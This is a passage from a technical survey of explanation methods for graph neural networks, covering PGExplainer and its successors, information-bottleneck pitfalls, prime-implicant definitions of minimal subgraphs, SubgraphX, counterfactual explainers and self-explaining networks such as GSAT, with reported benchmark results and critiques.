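Sharing one network across graphs can also hide what is unusual about a particular graph. The scoring network receives only two node vectors at a time, so any two edges with the same pair of vectors get the same score. In the toy network, an edge in the tree can also join nodes with values 6 and 7, and it would then score as high as the edge between a and b, even with a larger scoring network. When Luo and colleagues replaced their scoring network with a linear model, a deeper network or a GCN, the results changed little.

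A related risk is that the network learns what usually matters in the dataset. If NO₂ decides most predictions, the network will learn to score NO₂ bonds highly. Because it isn't refitted to each molecule, it may then highlight those bonds even where the classifier's prediction relies on something else. Chen and colleagues, in their work on surrogates, describe ReFine as trying to combine the two approaches by first learning edge probabilities for each class and then fine-tuning them for the individual graph.

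### The information bottleneck and its trivial solutions

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both look for a subgraph that is small but still predictive. The graph information bottleneck expresses this aim as a single objective, which also guides some networks that learn to select a subgraph while they learn to classify. It seeks the explanation G′ that minimises

I(G, G′) − α · I(G′, Y).

I is mutual information. The first term measures how much the explanation reveals about the whole graph, and minimising it favours compression. The second term measures how much the explanation reveals about the label Y, and α sets the balance between the two.

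*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2024) proves that a useless explanation can be optimal under this objective. For example, a dataset might have equally many house and ring graphs, with the motif in any of 16 equally likely positions. An explainer that marks the motif reveals 1 bit of information about the class and another 4 bits about the position. Its objective value is 5 − α.

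Now suppose that every graph also contains the same two tree edges. Another explainer could return the first of these edges for every house graph and the second for every ring graph. The choice of edge reveals 1 bit about the graph, and that bit gives the label, so the objective value is 1 − α. This explainer scores better than one that returns the real motif, even though the two edges have nothing to do with the class.

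The proof covers any task in which the graph affects the label only through some function h(G), such as "contains a house". This includes every task where the graph fully determines the label. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any optimal explanation G*. Build a new one, G′, by looking only at h(G) and drawing at random from the explanations that G* gives to graphs with that value.
2. G′ predicts the label as well as G* does, because both have the same statistical relation to h(G), and the label depends on nothing else.
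3. G′ reveals no more about the graph than G* does, because it was drawn without using anything beyond h(G).

So G′ is also optimal, yet it contains no information about the graph beyond the class. The construction does not require the drawn edges to exist in the graph. Getting a trivial explanation that is a real subgraph takes a further condition, such as the shared tree edges in the example.

Huang and colleagues propose replacing the label term with the cross-entropy between the true label and the classifier's prediction on G′. The code then fails for houses, since a good classifier given a single tree edge does not predict "house". GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already used a similar cross-entropy, though they did so for ease of computation. The theorem therefore applies to the idealised objective and does not show that the loss PGExplainer uses in practice has the same flaw.

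The new objective still relies on the classifier making sensible predictions for tiny subgraphs. The roof formula from the previous section gives P(house) = 0.02 when no edges are present, so the objective would rate an empty subgraph as an excellent explanation of "ring".

### Combining several scoring networks

Huang and colleagues also identify a limit in PGExplainer's design. A node's vector reflects only its own neighbourhood, so each edge's score depends only on the edge's surroundings. If a mutagenic molecule has an NO₂ group at one end and an NH₂ group at the other, one group may be enough for the explanation, but PGExplainer cannot leave out the other for that reason, since it scores the NO₂ bonds the same way whether or not a distant NH₂ group exists.

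They argue that no local explainer of this kind can be optimal when several motifs can each produce the label. The published proof is only an outline, and its argument about size does not cover every case, because the limit applies to the average size of explanations across the dataset. For example, if two six-edge motifs each occur in 30% of graphs, showing every motif present takes only 3.6 edges per graph on average, well within a limit of six.

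K-FactExplainer trains k scoring networks of the PGExplainer type and one more network that receives all the graph's node vectors. This additional network assigns each scoring network a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and an edge's probability is the weighted average of the k results. If one scoring network gives high scores to NO₂ and another to NH₂, the weights can depend on which groups the molecule contains. To choose k, the method first runs an ordinary PGExplainer and counts how many neighbourhoods are needed to cover its explanations.

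The table shows the mean AUCs over ten runs. The last column gives the best result from a separate experiment in which Huang and colleagues varied k from 1 to 60.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | K-FactExplainer, main result | K-FactExplainer, best over k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-Community | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.952 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.679 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
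| BA-2motifs | 0.566 | 0.821 | 0.588 |
| MUTAG | 0.843 | 0.915 | 0.915 |

The two experiments on BA-2motifs gave inconsistent results. The main result is an AUC of 0.821, but in the other experiment no value of k gave more than 0.588, and the paper does not explain the difference. The MUTAG result is more convincing, because the dataset has two motifs and AUC rose from 0.769 with one scoring network to 0.895 with three, while the standard deviation fell from 0.119 to 0.034.

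Huang and colleagues tested the argument more directly on BA-4motifs, a synthetic dataset with two motifs per class. They measured how much of a single motif appeared among the highest-ranked edges. Going from one scoring network to three raised this coverage from 0.442 to 0.712, but raised AUC only from 0.761 to 0.789. Concentrating on one of the two motifs does little to raise an explainer's AUC if the ground truth includes both.

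K-FactExplainer also improved on some tasks with only one motif, which locality cannot explain. Huang and colleagues attribute this to information lost when the classifier combines neighbours' messages. To test this, they lengthened the classifier's node vectors from 20 to 80 numbers. On BA-Community, going from 1 to 60 scoring networks raised AUC from 0.850 to 0.952 with the short vectors, but only from 0.893 to 0.897 with the long ones. The smaller gain fits their explanation. However, if lost information were the only cause, the long vectors with 60 networks should have reached at least the 0.952 that the short ones did.

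### Proxy graphs and later trained explainers

During the explainer's training, the classifier still receives subgraphs unlike the graphs it was trained on. An NO₂ group, for example, has only two bonds, while the molecules in the larger version of MUTAG have about 31 on average. The prediction for the group alone may therefore be unreliable even when the explanation is right. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, try to replace the subgraph with a graph that resembles the training data.

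ProxyExplainer keeps PGExplainer's scoring network and its binary concrete weights. It splits each graph into the explanation and the remainder. One auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, reconstructs the explanation. A second adds random noise to the compressed remainder before rebuilding it, so the background varies. ProxyExplainer adds the two outputs to form a proxy graph and uses the classifier's prediction on it to train the scoring network. Training alternates between the scoring network and the pair of auto-encoders.

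Chen and colleagues measured the resemblance as a distance between sets of graphs, based on statistics such as the number of neighbours per node. On MUTAG, the distance from the original molecules was 1.03 for the ground-truth subgraphs, 0.81 for PGExplainer's explanations and 0.32 for the proxy graphs. So even a perfect explanation, fed to the classifier on its own, would be far from the classifier's training data.

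ProxyExplainer had the highest AUC on all six datasets, averaged over ten seeds. It scored 0.977 against PGExplainer's 0.832 on MUTAG, 0.935 against 0.734 on BA-2motifs, and 0.934 against 0.660 on Alkane-Carbonyl, another molecular dataset. The gains were smaller on Benzene (0.845 against 0.793) and Fluoride-Carbonyl (0.758 against 0.702). MixupExplainer, a simpler method that attaches the explanation to a background from another graph, scored 0.906 on BA-2motifs but only 0.611 on Benzene. ReFine, which adds fine-tuning for each graph, beat PGExplainer on only one of the six datasets.

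These are large gains in plausibility, but the evidence on faithfulness is weaker. On MUTAG, a fidelity score that measures how far the prediction falls when explanation edges are missing rose only from 0.034 to 0.040. The generator also learns to reproduce the original graph, so if the explainer wrongly leaves the house in the remainder, the generator may rebuild it there. The classifier would then predict "house" even though the explanation missed it. The added noise makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

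The basic design has since spread to other tasks. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) applies it to knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which a GNN predicts missing links. It computes a score for each edge from the GNN's vectors, turns the scores into soft weights by a similar sampling method, and adds a constraint based on random walks to keep the explanation connected. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), for example, still uses PGExplainer as a reference method.

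## Defining minimal and stable subgraphs, and searching for them directly

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer rank edges with a learned mask, and a threshold turns the ranking into a subgraph. This procedure does not guarantee that the subgraph is minimal, or that the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes. Other methods search directly for subgraphs with these properties, which requires defining those properties exactly.

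### Three meanings of "minimal"

Suppose a classifier outputs "loop" for any graph that contains a closed loop. The house in the running example has three loops: the roof triangle (3 edges), the square below it (4 edges) and the outline of the whole house (5 edges). Which of them is minimal depends on the definition.

- A smallest sufficient subgraph has the fewest edges of all sufficient subgraphs. Only the triangle qualifies.
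- An irreducible subgraph is sufficient, but no smaller part of it is. All three loops qualify, because removing any edge opens the loop. "Minimal" has had this meaning so far.
- A prime implicant keeps the label however much of the rest of the graph remains, and no smaller part of it does. All three loops qualify again, because restoring other edges cannot remove a loop.

The third meaning differs from the first two for another classifier, which accepts a graph if every node has at least one neighbour. It accepts a single edge with its two end nodes, so this is a smallest sufficient subgraph. But if a third node is added back without its edges, the classifier rejects the graph. A prime implicant therefore needs an edge at every node, which takes at least 13 edges in the 25-node example.

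*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* formally requires that, for a classifier g, an input graph G and an explanation R, g(R′) = g(G) for every R′ with R ⊆ R′ ⊆ G. This condition covers only deletions from G, whereas the stronger property that Weinbauer and colleagues describe also covers added edges. A ring can therefore meet the condition even if adding edges to G would change the classifier's label.

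The term comes from logic. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) equates explanations from which nothing can be removed with prime implicants, and the smallest such explanations with smallest prime implicants. So prime implicants can differ in size, as the three loops do.

Finding one prime implicant takes few steps. If R guarantees the label within G, so does every larger part of G that contains R. A search can therefore start with the whole graph, try to delete each edge once, and keep every deletion that preserves the guarantee. The running example requires 26 checks.

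The same procedure can fail for ordinary sufficiency. Suppose a classifier outputs "even" when a graph has an even number of edges. In the 26-edge graph, deleting any single edge changes the label, so the search stops immediately and returns the whole graph, although the empty graph would have been sufficient.

Checking for prime implicants can take a lot of computation. Confirming by brute force that the triangle guarantees the label requires running the classifier on every combination of the other 23 edges, about 8.4 million graphs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the corresponding check for neural networks in general is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest prime implicant is even harder. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) places this problem, for logical formulas, one level higher in the standard hierarchy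 of hard problems.

Outside graphs, researchers reduce the computation by approximating the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave similarly into a smaller network whose output range contains the original output. *FAME* (2026) reports formal explanations for a ResNet image classifier, for which exact methods are intractable. Its explanations are minimal only with respect to the approximation, but it measures how far they could be from truly minimal ones.

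### Trivial explanations can have zero faithfulness

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* calls a smallest sufficient subgraph a trivial explanation. Such an explanation may reveal very little about the classifier. Suppose one classifier accepts a graph only if every node has a neighbour, and another accepts any graph that contains an edge. For any graph that both accept, each edge on its own is a trivial explanation under both. No collection of these explanations can distinguish the two classifiers, but prime implicants can.

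In tasks based on motifs, where a graph is labelled "house" because it contains a house, the smallest sufficient subgraph is also a prime implicant, since any larger part of the graph that includes it still contains the house. This argument depends on the motif remaining when other edges are added back, which is true of a house but might not be true of a plain ring.

The paper's main negative result is that a trivial explanation can have zero faithfulness. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of two parts:

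- Sufficiency is exp(−p), where p is the share of perturbations outside the explanation that change the label.
- Necessity is 1 − exp(−q), where q is the share of perturbations to the explanation itself that change the label.

As written, sufficiency ranges from 0.37 to 1 and necessity from 0 to 0.63.

The proof uses the classifier that checks whether a graph contains an edge, applied to any graph with at least two edges. A single edge is a trivial explanation. Whatever happens to that edge, another remains, so the label never changes. Therefore q, necessity and faithfulness are all zero.

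The theorem shows that such tasks exist, not that every trivial explanation is unfaithful. Nor does it show that the single edge is a bad explanation, since one edge is enough for the prediction. The entire graph has the best faithfulness score for this classifier because a high score requires an explanation to include every sufficient cause of the prediction, and a trivial explanation gives only one.

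### Two motifs, either of which is enough

The same conflict arises with realistic motifs. Suppose we attach a second house to the tree in the running example. The graph now has 33 edges, and the classifier outputs "house" if the graph contains at least one complete house.

| Subgraph | Edges | Sufficient | Necessary | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First house | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second house | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
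| Both houses | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| One edge from each house | 2 | No | Yes | No |

Each house is a smallest sufficient subgraph and a prime implicant, so even the strictest definition allows two correct answers. Neither house is necessary, because the other preserves the label. An explainer that returns one house on the first run and the other on the second is correct both times but lacks explanation stability.

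Two general results in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* explain the table. An explanation has maximum sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and it has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant. One house meets the first condition but not the second.

The faithfulness score also depends on the perturbations. If they remove the whole explanation, the 12-edge explanation made up of both houses scores 0.77, the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.63. If they delete only one edge at a time, one house always stays intact, and even this explanation scores zero.

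The number of correct answers can grow quickly with more motifs. If the classifier requires any five of ten identical houses, there are 252 smallest sufficient subgraphs.

### Prediction stability and RDT-fidelity

A prime implicant has to preserve the label in every case it covers. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) replaces this requirement with a probability. It keeps the selected part of the input unchanged, fills in the rest at random, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. This frequency is called RDT-fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed without losing too much information.

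Their method explains node labels, and its explanations consist of nodes and features instead of edges. As in GNNExplainer's feature mask, each random replacement comes from the feature's values in the dataset.

Funke and colleagues use an example to illustrate why random values matter. Their classifier adds up the node values and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Suppose four nodes hold 3, 3, 0 and 0, and each replacement value is equally likely to be any integer from −2 to 3.

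| Nodes kept | Label if the others become 0 | RDT-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.76 |
| One node with value 3 | Unchanged | 0.95 |
| Both nodes with value 3 | Unchanged | 1.00 |

When zeros replace the missing values, even an empty explanation seems sufficient. Random replacements show that it fails in about a quarter of cases.

Funke and colleagues also define a separate stability score, 1/(1 + p(1 − p)), where p is the RDT-fidelity. It is 1 when the label always survives, but also when it never does. For this reason, their search maximises p itself. The user sets a threshold τ, and the search proceeds as follows:

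1. It scores each node with all features, and each feature with all nodes, and selects the best single element.
2. In each later round, it tries the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and the ten highest-ranked remaining features, and keeps whichever addition gives the highest RDT-fidelity.
3. It stops when RDT-fidelity exceeds τ.

In the example, either node with value 3 is enough for τ = 0.85, but τ = 0.98 requires both. A variant of the method sets aside the selected elements and searches again. At τ = 0.85, it would return each of the two nodes as a separate explanation, so it can find some of the alternatives that a single search misses.

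The method guarantees that the estimated RDT-fidelity reaches the threshold, but not that the selection is as small as possible. It never removes an element, and finding the best selection is NP-hard. Each estimate uses 100 random replacements, so a round with 20 candidates runs the classifier 2,000 times.

Funke and colleagues tested Zorro on three citation networks with four GNN architectures. With τ = 0.85, its mean RDT-fidelity was between 0.86 and 0.88, compared with 0.51 to 0.73 for GNNExplainer and 0.35 to 0.64 for PGExplainer. This comparison favours Zorro because it optimises RDT-fidelity directly. With τ = 0.98, the means were only 0.96 to 0.97, slightly below the threshold. One likely reason is that the search stops at the first estimate above the threshold, which may be too high by chance.

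RDT-fidelity in this form is of little use for many graph classifiers. All nodes in the running example have the same features, so replacing features at random changes nothing and an empty explanation gets a perfect score of 1. A useful version would have to perturb the edges, for instance by rewiring the tree, but the score would then depend on which rewired graphs count as realistic.

### SubgraphX: tree search with Shapley values

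*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches the graph's structure directly. Given a trained classifier, an input graph and a maximum number of nodes, SubgraphX returns a connected subgraph within that limit. It uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works with any GNN architecture.

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible decisions and spends more time on branches that have given good results. The search starts from the whole graph. Each step removes one node and its edges and, if the graph splits into pieces, keeps only the largest one. A path ends when the subgraph is small enough.

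At each step, the search chooses the removal with the highest value of

Q + λ · R · √N / (1 + C).

Q is the average score of the final subgraphs the search has reached through this removal, R is the score of the subgraph the removal produces, C is the number of times the search has chosen this removal, and N is the total number of choices it has made from the current subgraph. The second term favours removals that the search has rarely tried. Yuan and colleagues run 20 such searches per graph and return the highest-scoring final subgraph.

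The score is a Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its players. The candidate subgraph is one player, each node outside it is a separate player, and the winnings are the predicted probability of the class. The Shapley value is the average amount that the subgraph adds to this probability when the players join in a random order.

This gives a sensible result for the graph with two houses. The first house adds 1 to the prediction unless all five nodes of the second have already joined. In a random order, that happens with probability 1/6, so the first house has a Shapley value of 5/6. A test that only removed the first house would give it an importance of zero.

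Exact Shapley values require too many runs of the classifier, so SubgraphX samples 100 groups of players and includes only nodes within L edges of the candidate, where L is the number of GNN layers. All other nodes have their features set to zero. If the second house is more than L edges away, it is never present, and the value of the first house rises from 5/6 to 1. For graph classifiers, the distance limit ignores the interactions between distant parts that pooling makes possible.

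Yuan and colleagues compared running times on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. Fidelity here is the drop in the prediction when the explanation is removed.

| Method | Time per graph | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, exact Shapley values for nearby nodes | Over 10 hours | Not available |
| Tree search, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
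| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX is 11 times faster than the version that samples from all nodes, probably mostly because that version drew 1,000 samples for each value instead of 100. The fidelity of SubgraphX is about three times that of the two mask-based methods. This is partly because a Shapley value, like fidelity, measures how much the prediction depends on the subgraph, so the search optimises something close to fidelity itself.

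Mahlau, Kayser and Berg (2023), in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, reimplemented SubgraphX and repeated some of the experiments on a smaller scale. On MUTAG, they confirmed that it had higher fidelity than GNNExplainer. Yuan and colleagues had called its running time reasonable without defining the term, so Mahlau and colleagues set the limit at ten times GNNExplainer's running time. SubgraphX took about seven times as long as GNNExplainer, compared with about five times in the original experiment.

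Mahlau and colleagues also found that more searches and samples improve quality but take more time. They improved both fidelity and speed by starting from a greedy solution and using fidelity as the score. The gain in fidelity is unsurprising, since the modified search optimises the same measure used to evaluate its results.

SubgraphX guarantees a connected subgraph of limited size, but not a sufficient or irreducible one. If a prediction depends on two distant groups, the explanation has to include a path between them or leave one out.

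### Integer programming and provable optima

Integer programming can prove that no solution is better than the one it finds. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with mixed-integer programming* (Gaines, Zhu and Bi, 2025) uses it to find the graph most typical of a class according to a classifier. The method, MIPExplainer, takes the network's weights, a target class and a number of nodes. It returns a new graph, which need not be part of any input.

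The program has a variable a for each possible edge, which must be 0 or 1, and linear constraints that reproduce the GNN's calculations. Message passing multiplies a by a node value x, which is not linear. The program therefore introduces a variable e for the product and, if x lies between −K and K, requires

−K·a ≤ e ≤ K·a and x − K(1 − a) ≤ e ≤ x + K(1 − a).

If a is 0, the first condition makes e equal 0. If a is 1, the second makes e equal x.

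The solver first allows fractional values for a, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the score. It then splits the problem into branches by fixing individual variables, and discards any branch whose upper limit is below the score of the best graph found so far. When no branches remain, the best graph found is optimal. If time runs out first, the remaining upper limit bounds how much better another graph could be.

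Solving time rises quickly with the size of the network and the graph. On a task that separates graphs with and without loops, finding a typical loop-free graph took about 5 seconds for five nodes and 144 seconds for eight. On MUTAG, the solver could almost never prove optimality within two hours, although the network had only 5,770 parameters.

An optimal solution, which maximises the classifier's output, can also be unrealistic. For mutagenic molecules, MIPExplainer returned carbon atoms that were all bonded to one another. With eight atoms, each carbon would have seven neighbours, but carbon forms at most four bonds.

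In principle, a similar program could find the smallest sufficient subgraph of one input. It would allow only edges from that input, require the subgraph to keep the original label, and minimise the number of edges. Gaines and colleagues use their program for a different purpose, so their results do not show how well this search would work.

### The smallest deletion that changes the label

Counterfactual explainers search for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. With the roof formula used earlier, removing any one of the three roof edges changes the prediction from "house" to "ring". Each roof edge is therefore a smallest counterfactual explanation, but none is sufficient on its own for the prediction "house".

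A deletion that leaves any prime implicant intact cannot change the label, so a successful deletion must remove something from every prime implicant. In the graph with two houses, it must remove at least one edge from each house, which gives 36 smallest successful deletions.

Running the classifier once on the remaining graph can confirm that a deletion works, but proving that no smaller deletion works is much harder. For a five-edge deletion in a 33-edge graph, a brute-force proof would have to rule out 46,937 smaller sets of edges.

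CF-GNNExplainer adapts GNNExplainer to this task. It takes a classifier and one graph, and optimises a set of edges to delete. Like GNNExplainer, it needs a new optimisation for every input and does not guarantee the smallest set. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* argues that optimising each graph separately also makes the result sensitive to noise, because the method can fit that graph's accidental details.

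That paper's own method, RCExplainer, uses decision boundaries that many graphs share. It applies to GNNs with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. After pooling, each graph is a point in a space that flat boundaries divide into regions, and all points in a region have the same predicted class. RCExplainer works in three stages:

1. It samples graphs from the training data and uses the gradient of the gap between the two highest class scores to calculate a nearby boundary for each.
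2. It combines boundaries into a region that contains many graphs of one class and few of any other. At each step, it adds the boundary that excludes the most unwanted graphs for each wanted graph it loses. It then sets the covered graphs aside and repeats the process until it has covered them all.
3. It trains a neural network to select edges, so that the selected subgraph falls inside the region and the rest of the graph falls outside.

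The output is a small set of edges that should be both sufficient and necessary. The shared boundaries make the explanation less dependent on noise in any one graph. However, they are only a sample of the boundaries, so a region may contain graphs of another class. The method also needs access to the network's internal values. Neither the region search nor the trained network is guaranteed to find the smallest deletion.

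Deletions can also cause distribution shift. If the label changes only because the remaining graph is unlike the training data, the deletion reveals a weakness of the classifier but does not explain the original prediction.

### CF²: sufficient and necessary together

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, argue that looking for sufficiency or necessity alone is incomplete. Their example is nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with an NO₂ group. A method that looks only for sufficiency may include this structure along with unnecessary edges from other rings. A method that looks only for necessity may return just three edges whose removal breaks the structure, without showing the whole structure.

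Their method, CF², takes a classifier and a graph, and learns masks over the edges and features. It seeks the smallest selection that meets two conditions:

- Factual: the selected part alone receives the original label.
- Counterfactual: the graph without the selected part receives a different label.

For a graph with one house, the whole house meets both conditions. For a graph with two, each smallest answer is one complete house plus a single edge from the other. Those seven edges contain a house, and removing them destroys both houses. There are 12 such answers, so combining the aims does not make the explanation unique. The stray edge would also be hard to understand without knowing how the method works.

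Like GNNExplainer, CF² penalises the sum of the mask's weights instead of the number of selected edges. The subgraph obtained from the mask may therefore not be the smallest possible, and it may not satisfy both conditions. Checking the conditions takes only two runs of the classifier, one on the subgraph and one on the rest of the graph.

### Fidelity, size and stability in one objective

Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, let the user decide how much each property matters. Their method takes a classifier, a graph, a maximum number of edges and three weights. It returns a connected subgraph that maximises

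w_f · fidelity + w_i · interpretability + w_s · stability.

A fixed limit, rather than a penalty, controls the explanation's size. Fidelity combines the effects of keeping only the explanation and of removing it. Interpretability measures how well the explanation matches a user-supplied list of motifs, with more weight on motifs typical of the predicted class. Stability measures how similar the explanation is to those for slightly altered versions of the graph, not whether the prediction stays the same.

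This definition is circular, because the explanations of the altered graphs should themselves be stable. Verma and colleagues avoid the problem by searching in two stages. The first finds explanations for the original and altered graphs using only fidelity and interpretability. The second searches the original graph again and rewards similarity to the first-stage explanations, giving more weight to those that scored well. Both stages use tree search to build subgraphs one node at a time, whereas SubgraphX starts with the whole graph and removes nodes.

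Building up is faster when explanations are small. On MUTAG, the method was 1.9 times as fast as SubgraphX with a limit of 12 edges and 3.9 times as fast with a limit of 6. On BA-2motifs, it was 11.6 to 29.9 times as fast, although the paper elsewhere gives 26.7 as the maximum speed-up.

The new method had higher fidelity than SubgraphX on MUTAG at every size limit, though the difference at six edges was sometimes within random variation. On BA-2motifs, it scored higher with limits of 10 and 12 edges, but SubgraphX scored higher with 6 and 8, which are closest to the size of the motifs. SubgraphX also scored higher on BAMultiShapes, another synthetic dataset.

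The stability weight had little effect on MUTAG, where stability and fidelity mostly rose together. The ratio of the fidelity and interpretability weights explained most of the variation in the results, and adding the stability weight explained at most 5.6 percentage points more. On BA-2motifs, adding it explained as much as 19.9 points more. However, the stability score is not fully independent of fidelity and interpretability, because it gives more weight to explanations that score high on both.

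The combined objective does not resolve the case of two houses either. Keeping only one house preserves the prediction perfectly, but removing that house has no effect. The fidelity formula takes the harmonic mean of these two results, so each house scores only about 0.02.

A weighted sum also misses some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose one subgraph scores 1 for fidelity and 0 for stability, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. A user might prefer the third, but any weighted sum of these two scores will rank one of the first two above it.

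## Graph networks that select their own explanatory subgraph

All the explainers described so far work on a trained classifier. A self-explaining network instead trains an extractor and a classifier together. It computes f(G) = g(e(G)), where the extractor e scores the edges or nodes of the whole graph G and the classifier g receives only the masked graph.

In joint training, the classifier learns from masked graphs, which reduces the distribution shift that affects GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, also found that post-hoc explanations can get worse as the explainer's loss falls. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask, another trained explainer, picked good edges in the first 5 to 10 rounds of training, when their loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but spoiled the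 explanations. A user without ground-truth explanations to compare against would not know when to stop training.

### GSAT: dropping edges at random

Miao and colleagues built a network called Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which processes a graph in four steps:

1. A GNN computes a vector for each node.
2. A small network takes the vectors of each edge's two end nodes and returns p_e, the probability of keeping that edge.
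3. A random draw keeps or drops each edge. As in PGExplainer, a smooth approximation to the draw lets gradients through.
4. The same GNN runs again on the thinned graph, and a final layer predicts the label.

The loss has two terms:

loss = cross-entropy + β · Σ_e [p_e ln(p_e / r) + (1 − p_e) ln((1 − p_e) / (1 − r))].

The second term pulls every keep-probability towards a fixed value r. Miao and colleagues used r = 0.5 for BA-2motifs and MUTAG and 0.7 elsewhere. They started training at r = 0.9 and lowered it by 0.1 every ten rounds. They set β to 1 divided by the number of edges and did not tune it.

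With r = 0.7, the penalty on an edge is 0 at p_e = 0.7, 0.36 at p_e = 1 and 1.20 at p_e = 0. It therefore discourages certainty about whether to keep an edge, but it does not favour small subgraphs, since the penalty for certainly dropping an edge is over three times the penalty for certainly keeping it. Training moves p_e away from 0.7 only if this improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

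If every edge in the 26-edge house graph has a keep-probability of 0.7, the penalty is zero, but all six house edges are kept in only 12% of draws, so the classifier often receives a house with missing edges.

| Keep-probabilities | House intact | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|
| All edges 0.7 | 12% of draws | 0 |
| House 1, tree 0.7 | Always | 0.08 |
| All edges 1 | Always | 0.36 |
| House 1, tree 0 | Always | 1.01 |

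The second row is the best of the four for a classifier that needs the whole house. The thinned graph still contains 14 of the 20 outside edges on average, so the explanation is instead the ranking of edges by p_e, from which a user can take as many as they like.

GSAT's penalty doesn't limit the subgraph's size or require it to be connected, so GSAT can mark several separate pieces. Miao and colleagues tested this on graphs labeled by whether they contained two or three houses. In the examples they show, GSAT highlighted all the houses.

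### What GSAT scored

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with post-hoc explainers and with two other self-explaining networks, IB-subgraph and DIR. Besides BA-2motifs and MUTAG, they used Spurious-Motif and MNIST-75sp, a dataset of handwritten digit images converted into graphs of small patches. Each graph in Spurious-Motif joins one of three motifs to one of three base graphs. Only the motif determines the label, but in the training data each motif appears with a matching base graph with probability b, so a model can learn to predict the label from the base graph instead. In the test data, motifs and base graphs are paired at random.

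The table gives the mean ROC AUC of the explanations, over ten random seeds for most methods. "Fine-tuned" means that GSAT started from an already trained GNN.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Best other baseline | GSAT | GSAT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.674 | 0.846 | 0.925 (GraphMask) | 0.987 | 0.974 |
| MUTAG | 0.620 | 0.609 | 0.910 (IB-subgraph) | 0.996 | 0.978 |
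| MNIST-75sp | 0.590 | 0.693 | 0.731 (GraphMask) | 0.834 | 0.837 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 0.626 | 0.695 | 0.782 (DIR) | 0.785 | 0.856 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.777 (DIR) | 0.741 | 0.856 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 0.589 | 0.723 | 0.667 (GraphMask) | 0.720 | 0.836 |

GSAT did very well on the first two datasets, and its scores there varied by only about half a point between seeds, while PGExplainer's standard deviation on MUTAG was 17 points. On Spurious-Motif, GSAT scored clearly higher than the other methods only with the pre-trained start. GSAT's MUTAG score deserves some caution because Miao and colleagues divided that dataset only into training and validation molecules. GSAT had therefore probably trained on most of the molecules whose explanations they scored.

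Random dropping accounts for much of the result. On Spurious-Motif with b = 0.7, replacing the random draws with fixed weights lowered AUC from 0.741 to 0.558, and removing only the penalty lowered it to 0.659. With PNA, a more expressive GNN, the same changes lowered AUC from 0.869 to 0.764 and 0.789, respectively.

The effect on accuracy was less consistent. At b = 0.5, GSAT raised the accuracy of GIN, the standard GNN in these tests, from 40% to 53%. PNA already reached 68% without GSAT, and adding GSAT at b = 0.9 lowered its accuracy from 61% to 57%. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) later retrained GSAT with their own network settings and could not fully reproduce its published predictive performance.

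GSAT's loss is a tractable bound on the information bottleneck objective. Miao and colleagues prove that the true explanation maximises this objective if the explanation determines the label, up to independent noise, and the label determines the explanation. The second condition is demanding, because if the house can appear in several places, you cannot tell from the label "house" which edges form it.

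Even when both conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the true explanation is one of the best answers. The trivial solutions that Huang and colleagues describe can tie with it.

### Is the explanation faithful by construction?

The classifier in a self-explaining network receives only the subgraph that the extractor selects, but this doesn't guarantee that the subgraph is the reason for the prediction. The extractor receives the whole graph and can base its selection on parts that it leaves out.

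Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the claim in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*. They compared the explanations from four networks, which did not include GSAT, with random subgraphs of the same size. One network, GISST, learns edge scores under a penalty for size. The other three, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare the input with learned prototypes, which are typical patterns for each class, and return the part of the graph that matches best.

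The experiments covered 14 combinations of network and dataset. They used two molecular datasets and two synthetic ones, but excluded ProtGNN from the synthetic data because it classified those graphs badly. In 11 combinations, the network's predicted label changed less often when it received only the explanation than when it received a random subgraph. In only 7 did deleting the explanation change the label more often than a random deletion did. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

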